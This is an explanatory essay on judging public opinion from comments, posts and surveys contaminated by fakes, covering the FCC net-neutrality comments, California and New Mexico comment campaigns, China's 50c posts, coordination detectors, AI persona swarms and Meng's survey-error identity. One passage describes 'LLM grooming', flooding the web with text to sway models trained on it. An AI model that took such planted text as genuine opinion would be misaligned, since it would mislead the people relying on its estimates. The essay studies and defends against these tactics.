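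In December 2017 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation showed registered voters a briefing with arguments from both sides, then asked them about the repeal. It found 83% opposed, including three-quarters of Republicans. Among the unique comments, 99.7% were opposed. The survey figure describes what voters thought after hearing the arguments, and many may have had no view beforehand. It is still a much better estimate of public opinion than the 99.7%, because the researchers chose whom to ask.

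The comparison also gives a rough measure of self-selection. Opponents of repeal outnumbered supporters by about 330 to 1 among the unique comments, but by only about 5 to 1 among voters, if the other 17% of voters all favoured repeal. On that assumption, opponents were almost 70 times as likely as supporters to write a comment of their own. The sample included only three supporters, so this last figure could be as low as 20 or higher than 300, but even 20 is large. Removing every duplicate would not have corrected this distortion.

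Someone who read only the unique comments would have been right that most voters opposed repeal but badly wrong about the size of the minority. The comments alone could not have confirmed even that most voters opposed it, and neither could a tally of posts.

### The case for counting form letters

In a passage quoted by VICE, Singel cautioned that the non-unique comments sent through online campaigns, which fell outside the 800,000, were not all fake. Advocacy groups on many issues write a letter, ask their members to sign it, and submit the copies. Signing such a letter is quite similar to answering a poll, since a poll respondent also picks from words that somebody else wrote.

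Discarding form letters leaves only comments from people who had the time, confidence and interest to write their own text, and there is no reason to expect them to agree with people who only signed. Removing copies does little harm when analysts want to know what arguments commenters made, but to count how many people took each side, they should keep one copy of the letter for each person who really agreed to it, which requires finding out who did.

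Packt Hub reports that Kao emailed people whose addresses appeared on FCC comments to ask whether they had sent them. Replies varied, but people listed as supporters of net neutrality confirmed that they had. The replies are useful evidence about the people who answered, but without a known sample and a good response rate they can't show how genuine commenters as a whole were divided, as a later attempt in California showed.

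### The campaign against California's clean-heat rules

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District voted 7–5 against rules to shift sales from gas heaters to electric ones. The district regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. The board had received more than 20,000 comments against the rules, whereas most agenda items attract fewer than ten. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". A public affairs consultant took credit for the campaign.

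Nobody has confirmed that AI wrote the comments, despite that headline. According to the Times article, it was unclear how the campaign had used AI. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive later denied using AI in this case but confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools for personalising messages.

Other people stated the claim with more certainty as they repeated it. *SB 1159* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI and public participation, quotes the bill's author as referring to "at least 20,000 public comments generated by AI". It also quotes a coalition of local governments that described the comments in similar terms. Both relied on press coverage, so they add no independent evidence.

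It is also unclear whether real people had agreed to the messages. CiviClick said it had contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates. If each comment came from a different person, about 4% responded, which is plausible for people on such a list. But the agency found several messages that came from a single CiviClick address and appeared to be from different people. Another message thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had written.

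The agency contacted 172 of the people named on the comments. Only five replied. Two confirmed their letters and three knew nothing about them. The agency correctly concluded that it could not judge the batch. The reasoning behind the contamination bounds applies here too. Any number of the 167 people who did not reply could have authorised their letters, so the share of the 172 who had not was somewhere between 2% and 99%. The 60% rate among those who replied may be too high, because people who discover that someone has used their name may be more likely to reply than people who simply sent a letter.

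The evidence of misuse is firmer in the San Francisco Bay Area, where ten people listed as opponents of similar rules told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had never sent the comments. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that a software company that uses AI, paid by a business-backed advocacy group, sent at least 85 of the comments. This does not establish how many of the 85 people objected to having their names used.

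### When every fake text is different

A language model can now write thousands of fake letters without a template, each with its own arguments, tone and personal details. Removing duplicates then does more harm than good, because it deletes form letters that real people sent and keeps the fakes.

Suppose 10,000 real people comment on a measure, 8,000 by signing form letters and 2,000 by writing their own, and each group is evenly split. Someone then adds 2,000 unique fake letters in support. In the raw count, 17% of comments are fake and 58% are supportive. After an analyst removes the form letters, half of the remaining comments are fake and 75% are supportive. If the analyst knows how many comments are fake but not which ones, genuine support could be anywhere from 50% to 70% before the removal and from 50% to 100% after it. Removing form letters worked as well as it did in 2017 because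 most of the fakes were copies or close variants.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not solve the problem either, because a genuine comment may be machine-written and a forged one can be typed by hand. The Assembly committee notes in its analysis that AI can help real people take part, including people with disabilities. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), the new California law signed on September 30 bans knowingly using AI to misrepresent that a person contacted an agency, but lets people use AI for their own comments, within a volume that an ordinary person might produce.

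Contacting the named commenters works as well with unique texts as with copies, because it does not depend on the wording. If an agency reached every person named on 400 randomly chosen comments, it could estimate the fake share to within about five percentage points. It would also learn which side the fakes favoured, which the bounds do not show. The main difficulty is getting replies. In August 2026 New Mexico began automatically emailing every commenter who gives an address, asking them to confirm the comment or report that they did not send it, according to the New Mexico Environment Department's *NMED bolsters public comment protections* (2026). An immediate email should reach people while they still remember what they wrote. But a fabricator can supply an address he controls and confirm the comment himself, so a confirmation is weaker evidence than a denial.

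Submission records offer another check that does not depend on the text. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, used them to examine 17,419 comments on an air permit for Project Jupiter, a planned data centre. *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments raise* (Bowling, 2026) reports that about 60% were the same supportive form letter. The letters came from about 9,000 internet addresses, most of which sent only one letter, and most of the letters listed out-of-state phone numbers. Another 4,700 comments, mostly opposed, came from 17 addresses. One computer sent 22 comments in the names of public officials and organisations, and several of those officials said they had not authorised the comments.

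These patterns are reason to suspect comments on both sides, but they don't show which ones are fake. An advocacy group that collects real people's comments and submits them from its own server would also produce hundreds of comments from one address, and someone fabricating comments can submit them from thousands of addresses. Several residents had already said that supportive letters used their names without permission, so the wide spread of addresses doesn't show that the form letters were genuine. In his letter, Torrez did not attribute any particular comment to anyone. He concluded that a number of the comments could not be used to measure public opinion until someone verified the record.

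If both large groups are in doubt, only about 12% to 15% of the comments remain. Treating every doubtful comment as possibly fake again gives bounds of 0% to 100%. Verification could narrow these bounds greatly, because the doubtful comments may include thousands of genuine ones.

A language model that retrieves the comments usually gets the text and a name. It cannot inspect the agency's server records, and it has no replies from the people named. It depends on investigators for both, and their findings may come too late. Torrez reported while the permit was still pending, but the Los Angeles Times published its investigation eight months after the air district's vote, and the full count of fake FCC comments took almost four years.

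## Fabricated posts and personas on social media

Investigators could contact the people named on the net neutrality comments, but few social media accounts carry a verifiable name, so researchers who suspect that posts are fake usually cannot find out whether they are right. A 2014 leak in China was a rare exception, because it included emails to a propaganda office in which people listed the fake posts they had written.

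### The Zhanggong archive

Journalists and academics long believed that the Chinese government had hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps two million, posing as ordinary citizens online. Their nickname, the "50c party", came from a rumour that they earned half a yuan (about eight US cents) per post. Nearly everyone who wrote about them thought their job was to argue with the government's critics.

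In December 2014 an anonymous blogger released two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. For *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) extracted 43,757 posts from the emails. Workers had sent in many of these posts to claim credit for finished assignments. More than 200 government agencies, including the tax bureau and the district court, produced 99.3% of the posts. Almost all the people who wrote them were state employees, and there was no sign that anyone paid them by the post.

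In a random sample of 200 of these posts, none argued with critics or taunted foreign countries. If 5% of the full set had done so, the chance of finding none in the sample would have been about 1 in 30,000. An estimated 80% of the posts were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs, and another 14% were uncontroversial praise or suggestions.

The posts came in bursts. More than 18,000 appeared around the Qingming festival, when people honour the dead and officials watch for protests. Right after riots in Shanshan, in Xinjiang, the district reported hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development. King and colleagues infer that the government wanted to distract people from events that might bring crowds onto the streets. They say they are less certain of this motive than of what the posts contained, and they could not measure whether the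 posts distracted anyone.

### From one district to 448 million posts

To find out whether Zhanggong was typical, the researchers looked for similar accounts in 100 randomly chosen counties. They selected accounts on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, that had commented on or forwarded a local government post and had ten or fewer followers. These accounts posted much the same mix as those in Zhanggong, with 64% cheerleading and 8% argument or taunting.

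They then sent private messages to a sample of these accounts, praising a comment and asking whether the owner had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term for this work. Of those who replied, 59% said yes, compared with 57% of people known from the archive to do the work and 19% of ordinary users. The close match between the first two figures supports the two rules. But only 6.5% replied, and the paper omits the sample size to protect respondents, so readers cannot tell how large a difference the survey could have missed.

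The national estimate builds up from the archive in five steps:

1. The archive contains 30,215 posts from one 365-day period.
2. The two rules identify 1,031 accounts in the district, of which only 202 appear in the archive. Multiplying 30,215 by 1,031/202 gives 154,216 posts.
3. That is 0.531 posts for each internet user in the district.
4. At the same rate, Jiangxi as a whole would produce 10.65 million.
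5. Dividing by the number of internet users in Jiangxi, then multiplying by China's 617.58 million, gives 448 million.

The last two steps are inconsistent. Step 4 assumes about 20 million internet users in Jiangxi and step 5 assumes 14.68 million, which raises the rate from 0.531 posts per user to 0.7255. If both steps used the same number of users, that number would cancel out and the total would be 328 million. Both totals are rough, because they scale up data from one district more than 2,000 times, but the operation was huge by either estimate.

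The fabricated posts were still few beside everything else people wrote. By the paper's figures, about 212 million of the 448 million went to commercial sites, which carried some 80 billion posts a year, so roughly 1 in 380 posts there was fabricated. (The paper gives 1 in 178, which would be right only if all 448 million had gone to those sites.) Contamination at that level would barely change a tally of opinion, but the average is misleading because the posts arrived in bursts on chosen subjects. Fakes would have made up a far higher share of posts about revolutionary martyrs during Qingming, but hardly any of the arguments about a disputed policy. Estimating opinion therefore requires knowing the fabricated share of posts on the question asked.

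The choice of site can affect an estimate of public opinion more than fake posts do. When an early draft of the study attracted attention, the Global Times, a state newspaper, replied that Chinese society generally agreed on the need for public opinion guidance. King and colleagues tested this claim on comments that took a position, and found that 82% were supportive on the newspaper's own site but only 30% on Weibo. Fake comments and the newspaper's nationalist readership may each explain part of that gap, and neither figure measures what the Chinese public thought.

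### Finding coordination without a leak

Groups and individuals outside government also organise such campaigns. For *Manufacturing Consensus*, Woolley (2023) spent eight years doing fieldwork among people who build, fight and experience them. Organisers use bots (automated accounts), sockpuppets (real people with false identities) and partisan influencers to create a bandwagon effect, in which people adopt a view because it seems popular. In the Democracy Paradox interview *Samuel Woolley on Bots, Artificial Intelligence, and Digital Propaganda* (2023), Woolley half-jokingly called the spread of these techniques "a democratization of propaganda".

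A detector that looks only for bots will miss many of these accounts. People wrote the Zhanggong posts, for example. In *Political Astroturfing on Twitter*, Keller, Schoch and colleagues (2019) looked instead for signs that accounts were working together. They studied a campaign that South Korea's secret service ran during the 2012 presidential election. Investigators had recovered account names from agents' laptops.

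An organiser wants thousands of convincing and varied characters. In *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022) argue that the people hired to play them have little reason to make the effort, so they copy text, run several accounts at once and post during office hours. To detect such accounts, the researchers linked two accounts if both posted the same message, or repeatedly retweeted the same messages, within a minute of each other. They counted any account with at least one link as detected.

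On average, the test caught 74% of the accounts in each large campaign studied, most of which Twitter had exposed. In the American campaign of Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that ran fake accounts, it caught more than 80% and flagged about 1% of a matched group of ordinary users. A genuine German campaign for Covid vaccination showed no more of this coordination than randomly chosen users.

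The 74% may be too high, because Twitter could have found the campaigns by looking for similar traces and missed those that left none. The South Korean case avoids that problem. However, all of the data came from before 2022, and producing varied text still took human effort then.

### Whether a false majority changes real opinion

A campaign may also change what real people say or believe, and removing its posts will not undo that. The evidence is better for effects on what people say than on what they believe. In the spiral-of-silence survey described in the first section, people who felt outnumbered were half as likely to post. This is only a correlation, and many of them may have been right that they were outnumbered.

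But suppose a fake majority had the same effect. The public is evenly split, and normally 10% of each side posts once. After fake supporters flood the site, only 5% of opponents post. Supporters now write 67% of the genuine posts, and even a detector that removes every fake post will leave that figure unchanged. A confidential survey would still find an even split.

Fake accounts can also encourage people who already hold a view. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used invented US-based and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States. An influencer's posts can be sincere even when some of the support for them is fake.

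Evidence that campaigns change beliefs is weaker. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites research on the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation. The research found that 1% of users saw 70% of the operation's content, and it detected no effect on opinions or turnout. This was one campaign with a narrow audience, so false majorities may still persuade people in other cases. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) still treats the influence of such campaigns on public opinion as an open question.

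If a campaign changes people's minds, their new views are part of public opinion, and a model should report them like any others. The model should leave views that people only appear to hold out of its estimate. A good survey can make this distinction because it counts the people who changed their minds and excludes the invented ones.

### What language models change

Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes the limits that made older campaigns clumsy. They define malicious AI swarms as AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, and adapt to responses as they arrive. These swarms need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

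Such a swarm could produce "synthetic consensus". Its agents join separate communities and push the same claim in each one's style. Real users then see apparent agreement among groups that normally disagree, take it as independent confirmation and share the claim. A crowd's judgement is informative only if its members judge independently, so a thousand agents run by one operator add almost no information.

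This would also defeat the test based on copied text, just as unique AI-written letters defeat the removal of duplicates. *IO Factory* (2026), a paper on simulated campaigns, describes the risk as accounts whose behaviour looks dispersed but is coordinated across the system.

The same paper on swarms warns of "LLM grooming", in which operators flood the web with text so that future models will train on it. Its example is the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of domains. The sites are awkward to use and get few human visitors, which suggests that they are meant for web crawlers. This is reasonable evidence of intent, but it doesn't show how much such pages change a model's answers.

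Much of this remains a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms as conditional. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) say in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that there is still no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect operations that combine people and AI to come first.

### What operations have achieved so far

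Parts of the forecast have already come true. Iran, China and groups in Israel used AI agents to open fake accounts, fill them with posts and coordinate their messages, as Frenkel, Tan and Volz reported in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (2026). Their sources, mainly unnamed officials and security researchers, considered the campaigns crude. Accounts can run themselves this way without learning and adapting as a group, so the report doesn't show that full swarms exist.

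Generative AI has also become routine in campaigns that people direct. It appeared in every coordinated network described in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), sometimes only as a profile photo and sometimes as a complete synthetic persona with videos, a biography and research articles. The audiences were modest:

| Operation | Reported followers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian accounts posing as Americans | Nearly 80,000 | *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of the Times report |
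| Russian network targeting Armenia's June election | About 9,600 on Facebook and 10,400 on Instagram | Meta |
| Russian network with a fake research institute | About 8,000 on Facebook and 900 on Instagram | Meta |
| Russian network targeting the EU and Ukraine | About 1,300 on Facebook | Meta |

Even if every follower of the Iranian accounts were a different American adult, they would make up only about 0.03% of US adults, and some of the followers may be fake too. The network with the fake research institute also ran surveys with leading questions and advertised the results as statistics, so a single operation contaminated both posts and polls.

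Other operations fared no better. The Israeli company IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts and had AI agents run them, but its co-founder said that only about 1,000 worked and that the agents were not very successful, according to The Jerusalem Post. He described the project as defensive research and denied running influence campaigns. A Russia-linked operation used ChatGPT to build a research institute that listed real experts without their consent, but its posts reached few people, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

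Using AI to write posts does not seem to determine how well they do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) found that some posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. The popularity of the accounts that posted them was probably a main reason for the difference.

These figures all come from detected operations, so they may understate what the best-hidden ones achieve. They also measure reach among people, which is a poor guide to the effect on a language model. A post that nobody viewed can still appear in a model's search results or training data alongside one that a million people saw.

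### Real people mistaken for fakes

Suppose a detector flags 80% of fake accounts and 1% of real ones, roughly as the coordination test did in the American case. If 100 of 10,000 accounts are fake, it will flag 80 fake accounts and 99 real ones, so more than half of the flagged accounts will be real. If 5,000 are fake, only about 1% of the flagged accounts will be real. Researchers often test detectors on samples with many fakes, which resemble the second case more than an ordinary search would.

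The 1% may also rise in larger collections. The coordination test flags an account for matching any other account, so each real user has more chances of an accidental match in a larger collection. Real movements create further matches. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that memes, viral trends and hashtags also make people act similarly at the same time. The German vaccination campaign passed the test, but its supporters posted personal messages. A union that asks its members to post a prepared sentence at noon might fail it.

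These errors can make an estimate worse than it would be with no filter. For example, a measure might have 500 genuine supporters, 500 genuine opponents and 100 fake supporters, so the raw count shows 55% support. A filter then removes 80 of the fakes, 2% of the opponents and, because they are organised, 30% of the genuine supporters. That leaves 370 accounts in support and 490 opposed, or 43% support. Genuine support is 50%, so the raw count was about 5 points too high and the filtered count is 7 points too low.

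People make similar mistakes without software. King and colleagues examined 128 posts by users accused of belonging to the 50c party. About 65% were argument or taunting and only 5% were cheerleading, almost the reverse of the proportions in the archive. The accused included a comedian, a lawyer and a former chief economist of the World Bank. The accusers had apparently learned to suspect anyone who defended the government in an argument, although the real 50c party almost never did this.

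A larger case followed in October 2026, after Ukrainian drones struck three data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex. Posts on X claimed that accounts supporting Donald Trump, Reform UK and the German party AfD had suddenly gone quiet, and that this proved Russia ran them. Six of the posts received 6.3 million views in total. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* traced the claims largely to a chart of automated traffic from Yandex's network. Most of that traffic comes from the company's search crawler, and the chart does not count social media accounts.

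Graphika, which analyses online networks, then checked the accounts it tracks. On the Sunday of the third strike, 1,022 accounts in AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts, compared with 42,040 from 1,037 accounts a week earlier. The 4% fall was well within the usual variation. This removes the supposed evidence that Russia ran the accounts, although it doesn't prove that all of them were genuine.

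A confirmed campaign of fake posts can also make genuine opinion look suspect. OpenAI exposed a Chinese-origin operation that spread hostile messages about AI data centres, and found that most of its posts attracted little or no engagement. PC Gamer pointed out that OpenAI did not claim the operation caused people's dislike of data centres. A model that retrieved the report and treated the opposition as invented would make the same mistake as the people who shared the Yandex chart.

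### What a model can infer from signs of coordination

Signs of coordination are a good reason to ignore the number of posts expressing a view. If 1,000 accounts post the same sentence within a minute, a model should treat them as one source until it has evidence that separate people chose to take part. It should not conclude that the public holds the opposite view, because fake posts support both popular and unpopular positions. Both sides of the net neutrality debate had millions of fake comments, and IntelEye's agents both supported and opposed Israel's prime minister.

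Turning the share of flagged accounts into an estimate of contamination takes two further numbers. Let f be the flagged share, d the share of fakes that the detector catches, and p the share of real accounts that it flags by mistake. The fabricated share e is then

e = (f − p) / (d − p)

Suppose the detector flags 10% of the accounts that discuss a measure, and 60% of the accounts support it. If the detector catches 74% of fake accounts and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones, about 12% of the accounts are fake. By the contamination bounds from the net neutrality case, genuine support is between 54% and 68%. But if newer personas vary their text so well that the detector catches only 20% of them, the same 10% means 47% of the accounts are fake, and genuine support could be from 24% to 100%. Nobody can work out the detector's catch rate from the posts alone, and it is likely to fall as personas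 improve.

Unlike the researchers who developed these tests, a chatbot using an ordinary search does not get the posting histories or timing needed to link accounts. It can look for a published investigation and discount the accounts named there, but the split of opinion in the remaining posts is still not an estimate of what the public thinks.

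## Large samples that do not represent the public

Two very large US surveys badly overestimated Covid vaccination in 2021, mainly because the people who answered differed from the public. The errors are known because officials were counting vaccinations. Another study estimated the 2020 presidential vote fairly well from a few thousand Twitter accounts, a far less representative sample, but it needed a lot of outside information.

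### The vaccination surveys

In the first months of 2021, three surveys regularly asked American adults whether they had been vaccinated against Covid. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared the answers with the first doses counted by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC):

| Survey | Answers | Recruitment | Overestimate in May 2021 |
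|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | About 250,000 a week | Facebook news feed | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 every two weeks | Texts and emails | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | About 1,000 a wave | Panel recruited by post | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the two large surveys' intervals almost always missed it. The CDC's count was imperfect, but even if it was off by 5%, the Facebook survey overestimated vaccination by at least 14 percentage points.

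Both large surveys used random sampling. Facebook sampled its active users, and the Census Bureau sampled households. But the bureau had a phone number or email address for only about 81% of households, and only about 75,000 of the roughly one million it contacted for each wave replied. Axios–Ipsos recruited from a list of postal addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none.

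Poor weighting explains part of the error. The Facebook survey did not weight by education or race, so people without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, remained underrepresented by nearly 20 points. But the Census survey weighted by both, and its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave from March using only age and gender, as Facebook's survey mostly did. This raised the Axios–Ipsos overestimate from about one point to two, while Facebook's was 11, so most of the difference between the two surveys came from who had answered them.

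The Facebook survey team had advised using it for comparisons and treating its individual estimates with caution. But both large surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. In March their rankings of the states agreed only weakly with the CDC's, though by May they agreed much more closely.

Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them missed the CDC's figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates for people aged 18 to 59. In 29 of them, the error was too large to be due to chance, and the median error was 9.8 points.

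### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng had already shown how such errors arise. According to Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, the error in any sample average is the product of three terms:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that answered. The middle term is very large when almost nobody answers and falls to zero when everyone does.

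The spread of opinion, σ, is the standard deviation of the public's answers. For a yes-or-no question on which a share p of the public would say yes, σ is √(p(1 − p)). It is 0.5 when the public is evenly split and zero when everyone agrees, in which case a single answer is enough to establish public opinion.

The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation between answering the survey and holding the opinion, across the whole population. If supporters and opponents are equally likely to answer, ρ is zero. If supporters are more likely to answer, it is positive and the survey overstates support.

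The identity follows from algebra alone. Each person gets a 1 if they answered and a 0 if they did not. The sample average minus the population average equals the covariance between those numbers and the opinion, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the 1s and 0s is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives the middle term. The identity does not require a random sample, but it assumes that the recorded answers are true.

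In the week of 14–20 March 2021, 249,954 people answered the Facebook survey, out of about 255 million US adults. The survey put vaccination at 46% and the CDC put it at 35.2%, an error of 0.108. With f at 0.00098, the middle term is 31.9, and σ is 0.478. So ρ must be 0.108 / (31.9 × 0.478), or about 0.007. (This treats the weighted 46% as a raw count.)

The correlation of 0.007 is small mainly because so few people answered. The survey included about 128 of every 100,000 vaccinated adults and 82 of every 100,000 unvaccinated adults, so vaccinated adults were 1.57 times as likely to be in it. In a random sample, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.00006, less than a hundredth as large.

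The *effective sample size* is the size of a simple random sample that would typically have an error as large as the survey's. It is approximately

f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

For that week in March, the survey of a quarter of a million respondents was about as accurate as a random sample of 20 people. By April, according to Bradley and colleagues, it was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10.

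Meng's main example was the 2016 presidential election. Data from a large election survey suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, are about as accurate as a random sample of 400. If the correlation were 0.05, even answers from half of all eligible voters would be no more accurate than a random sample of 400.

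### Why more data makes a wrong answer look certain

If the Facebook survey had recruited people in the same way but stopped at 50 respondents, its estimate would still have tended towards 46%, but with a margin of error of about 14 points, wide enough to include the true 35.2%. With 1,000 respondents the margin would have been 3 points, and with 250,000 it is about 0.2. The estimate is equally wrong at each sample size, but the margin shrinks until the true figure is about 50 margins away from the estimate. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

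Recruiting more people in the same way would not reduce the error. The middle term of the identity falls as f rises, but vaccinated people remain 1.57 times as likely to answer, so ρ grows with the sample and offsets the fall. With 1,000 respondents, ρ would have been about 0.0004 instead of 0.007, and the error would still have been 10.8 points.

Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in the sample answered. Bradley and colleagues could calculate it only because they had the CDC's count. A language model that retrieves a million posts on a carbon tax has no comparable count.

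A model can also misestimate public opinion by weighting surveys in proportion to their size. In March, Axios–Ipsos, the better survey, put vaccination at about 36% with 995 respondents. Pooling it with the Facebook survey by number of respondents gives 46.0%, almost the same as the Facebook estimate alone. Meng recommends giving small, high-quality sources far more weight than they would get based on size.

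### Estimating a vote from Twitter accounts

Cerina and Duch (2025) started with a worse sample than Facebook's and tried to correct it. In *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, which Royal Society Open Science published in March 2026, they used Twitter accounts to estimate each state's vote in the 2020 presidential election. Labelling an account with a language model cost about one cent, compared with more than $70 for a respondent in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a high-quality academic survey.

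They first collected about 3 million tweets that mentioned Trump or Biden, from 492,539 users, by searching around the centre of every congressional district. Each day from 1 October, they randomly selected users who had posted at least ten times, for a final sample of 4,459.

They then gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, each user's name, self-description, location and ten tweets. It chose the most likely category for the user's state, age, sex, ethnicity, education, income, 2016 vote and 2020 vote.

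The users' true answers were unknown, so the researchers also paid people to label them. For 3,537 users with both labels, the model and the human agreed on the 2020 vote 81% of the time. Most disagreements were about whether someone would vote at all, and one chose Biden and the other Trump in only 2.5% of cases. Income was much harder to label. The researchers estimate that, in a sample of 1,000, replacing a human labeller with the model would classify about 590 more people as living in households earning over $100,000.

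The model labeled 68% of the users who backed Biden or Trump as Biden supporters, but Biden won about 52% of the two-party vote. His supporters were therefore nearly twice as likely as Trump's to be in the sample, a worse imbalance than in the Facebook survey.

#### Multilevel regression and post-stratification

The researchers divided the population into 117,844 cells, using census data and estimates of how each group had voted in 2016. One cell consisted of an estimated 198 Black men in Alabama who were aged 55 to 64, had no degree, had household incomes of $50,000 to $75,000, and had voted Republican. The sample had only 4,459 users, so at least 96% of the cells had no users in them.

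*Multilevel regression* fills the gaps by estimating separate effects for characteristics such as state, age group and income band, then adding them up to predict support in every cell. When an effect is based on few people, the model pulls it towards the average or towards similar groups, such as neighbouring states. Suppose a state has four sampled users who all back one candidate, and support in similar states averages 60%. A simplified model that gives that average the weight of 16 people would estimate (4 × 100% + 16 × 60%) / 20, or 68%, instead of 100%.

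Post-stratification then multiplies the predicted support in each cell by the number of people in it, adds up the results for a state, and divides by the state's population. It is the same correction that pollsters make for graduates, applied to many traits at once. Researchers often call the whole procedure MRP.

#### Correcting for who is on Twitter

MRP assumes that sampled people in a cell vote like everyone else in it. That fails if Biden supporters are more likely to tweet about the election than other people with the same traits. Cerina and Duch therefore added a correction that, in effect, divides the odds of support by the ratio between the two sides' chances of being sampled.

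For example, if supporters outnumber opponents two to one in the national sample but the country is evenly split, supporters were twice as likely to be sampled. If the model predicts 75% support in a state, or odds of three to one, correcting for this halves the odds to 1.5 to one, or 60%.

Calculating this ratio requires knowing how the country is split. Cerina and Duch took that split from the average of national estimates by FiveThirtyEight, a site that combined polls. The method therefore starts with a national figure from conventional polling and uses the tweets to estimate how states differ.

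### How accurate it was

The errors below are for the margin between the two parties in each state. They are root-mean-square errors, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large misses.

| Source | People | Error | 90% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users labelled by GPT-3.5, ten tweets each | 4,459 | 6 points | 65% |
| Twitter users labelled by GPT-3.5, five tweets each | 30,154 | 10 points | 14% |
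| Twitter users labelled by paid workers | 4,293 | 11 points | 47% |
| The paid workers' own survey answers | 2,492 | 9 points | 84% |
| ANES respondents | 8,280 | 3 points | 100% |
| FiveThirtyEight | – | 5 points | 88% |

The best Twitter estimate came close to FiveThirtyEight's, which is impressive for an unrepresentative sample. But its 90% intervals were much too narrow, since only 65% of them contained the result.

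The larger Twitter sample did worse. Cerina and Duch think this is mainly because five tweets gave the model too little information, but they had also found in simulations that stated ranges become less reliable as a biased sample grows.

The estimates had a 0.99 correlation with the state results, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because states rarely change much between elections. Shifting every state's 2016 result by the true national swing, which nobody knows beforehand, also gives a correlation of 0.99, with an error of only 3 points. A harder test is whether a method can identify which states moved more than others. The tweets explained 22% of that variation for the Democratic vote and a little over 40% for the Republican vote, compared with about 60% for FiveThirtyEight.

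The tweets also tracked changes in Democratic support better than changes in Republican support. During the final month, the correlation between the tweet-based estimate and the polling average was 0.83 for Democratic support but only 0.2 for Republican support.

GPT-3.5's training data ran to September 2021, so it could have included the election result. Cerina and Duch think this probably didn't drive their results, because the model labelled each user separately. A follow-up, *PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025), provides better evidence. It used a model whose training had ended a year before the 2024 election to label about 1,050 users in late October 2024.

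The method picked the right winner in 50 of 51 contests, all except Nevada. This is less impressive than it sounds, because assuming that every state would vote as it had in 2020 would have got 45 right, and shifting each state's 2020 margin five points towards Trump would have got all 51. The error on the margin was 7.3 points across all states but about 3 in the seven swing states, and only 61% of the 90% intervals contained the result. So knowing the outcome does not seem to explain the method's success in 2020, but it was overconfident in both elections.

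### What the method needs

Cerina and Duch set out conditions for using the method on other subjects. People must post about the subject often and clearly enough for a model to infer their views, which rules out many private or dull subjects, such as choice of razor. The posts and profiles must also reveal traits that explain who is on the platform. Researchers need population figures for those traits, but many countries have no recent census data in a usable form. They also need an outside figure for overall support, such as a good poll or a past result.

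#### When the accounts are synthetic personas

The method also depends on the accounts belonging to real people. Cerina and Duch cite an older estimate that 9–15% of active accounts were bots, and argue that coordinated networks are usually too small to affect a random sample much. They are more worried about accounts run by generative AI. In the 2024 study, Cerina asked the language model whether each account belonged to a real person or some other kind of entity. That should remove news outlets and obvious bots, but it may miss synthetic personas, which are designed to pass as real people.

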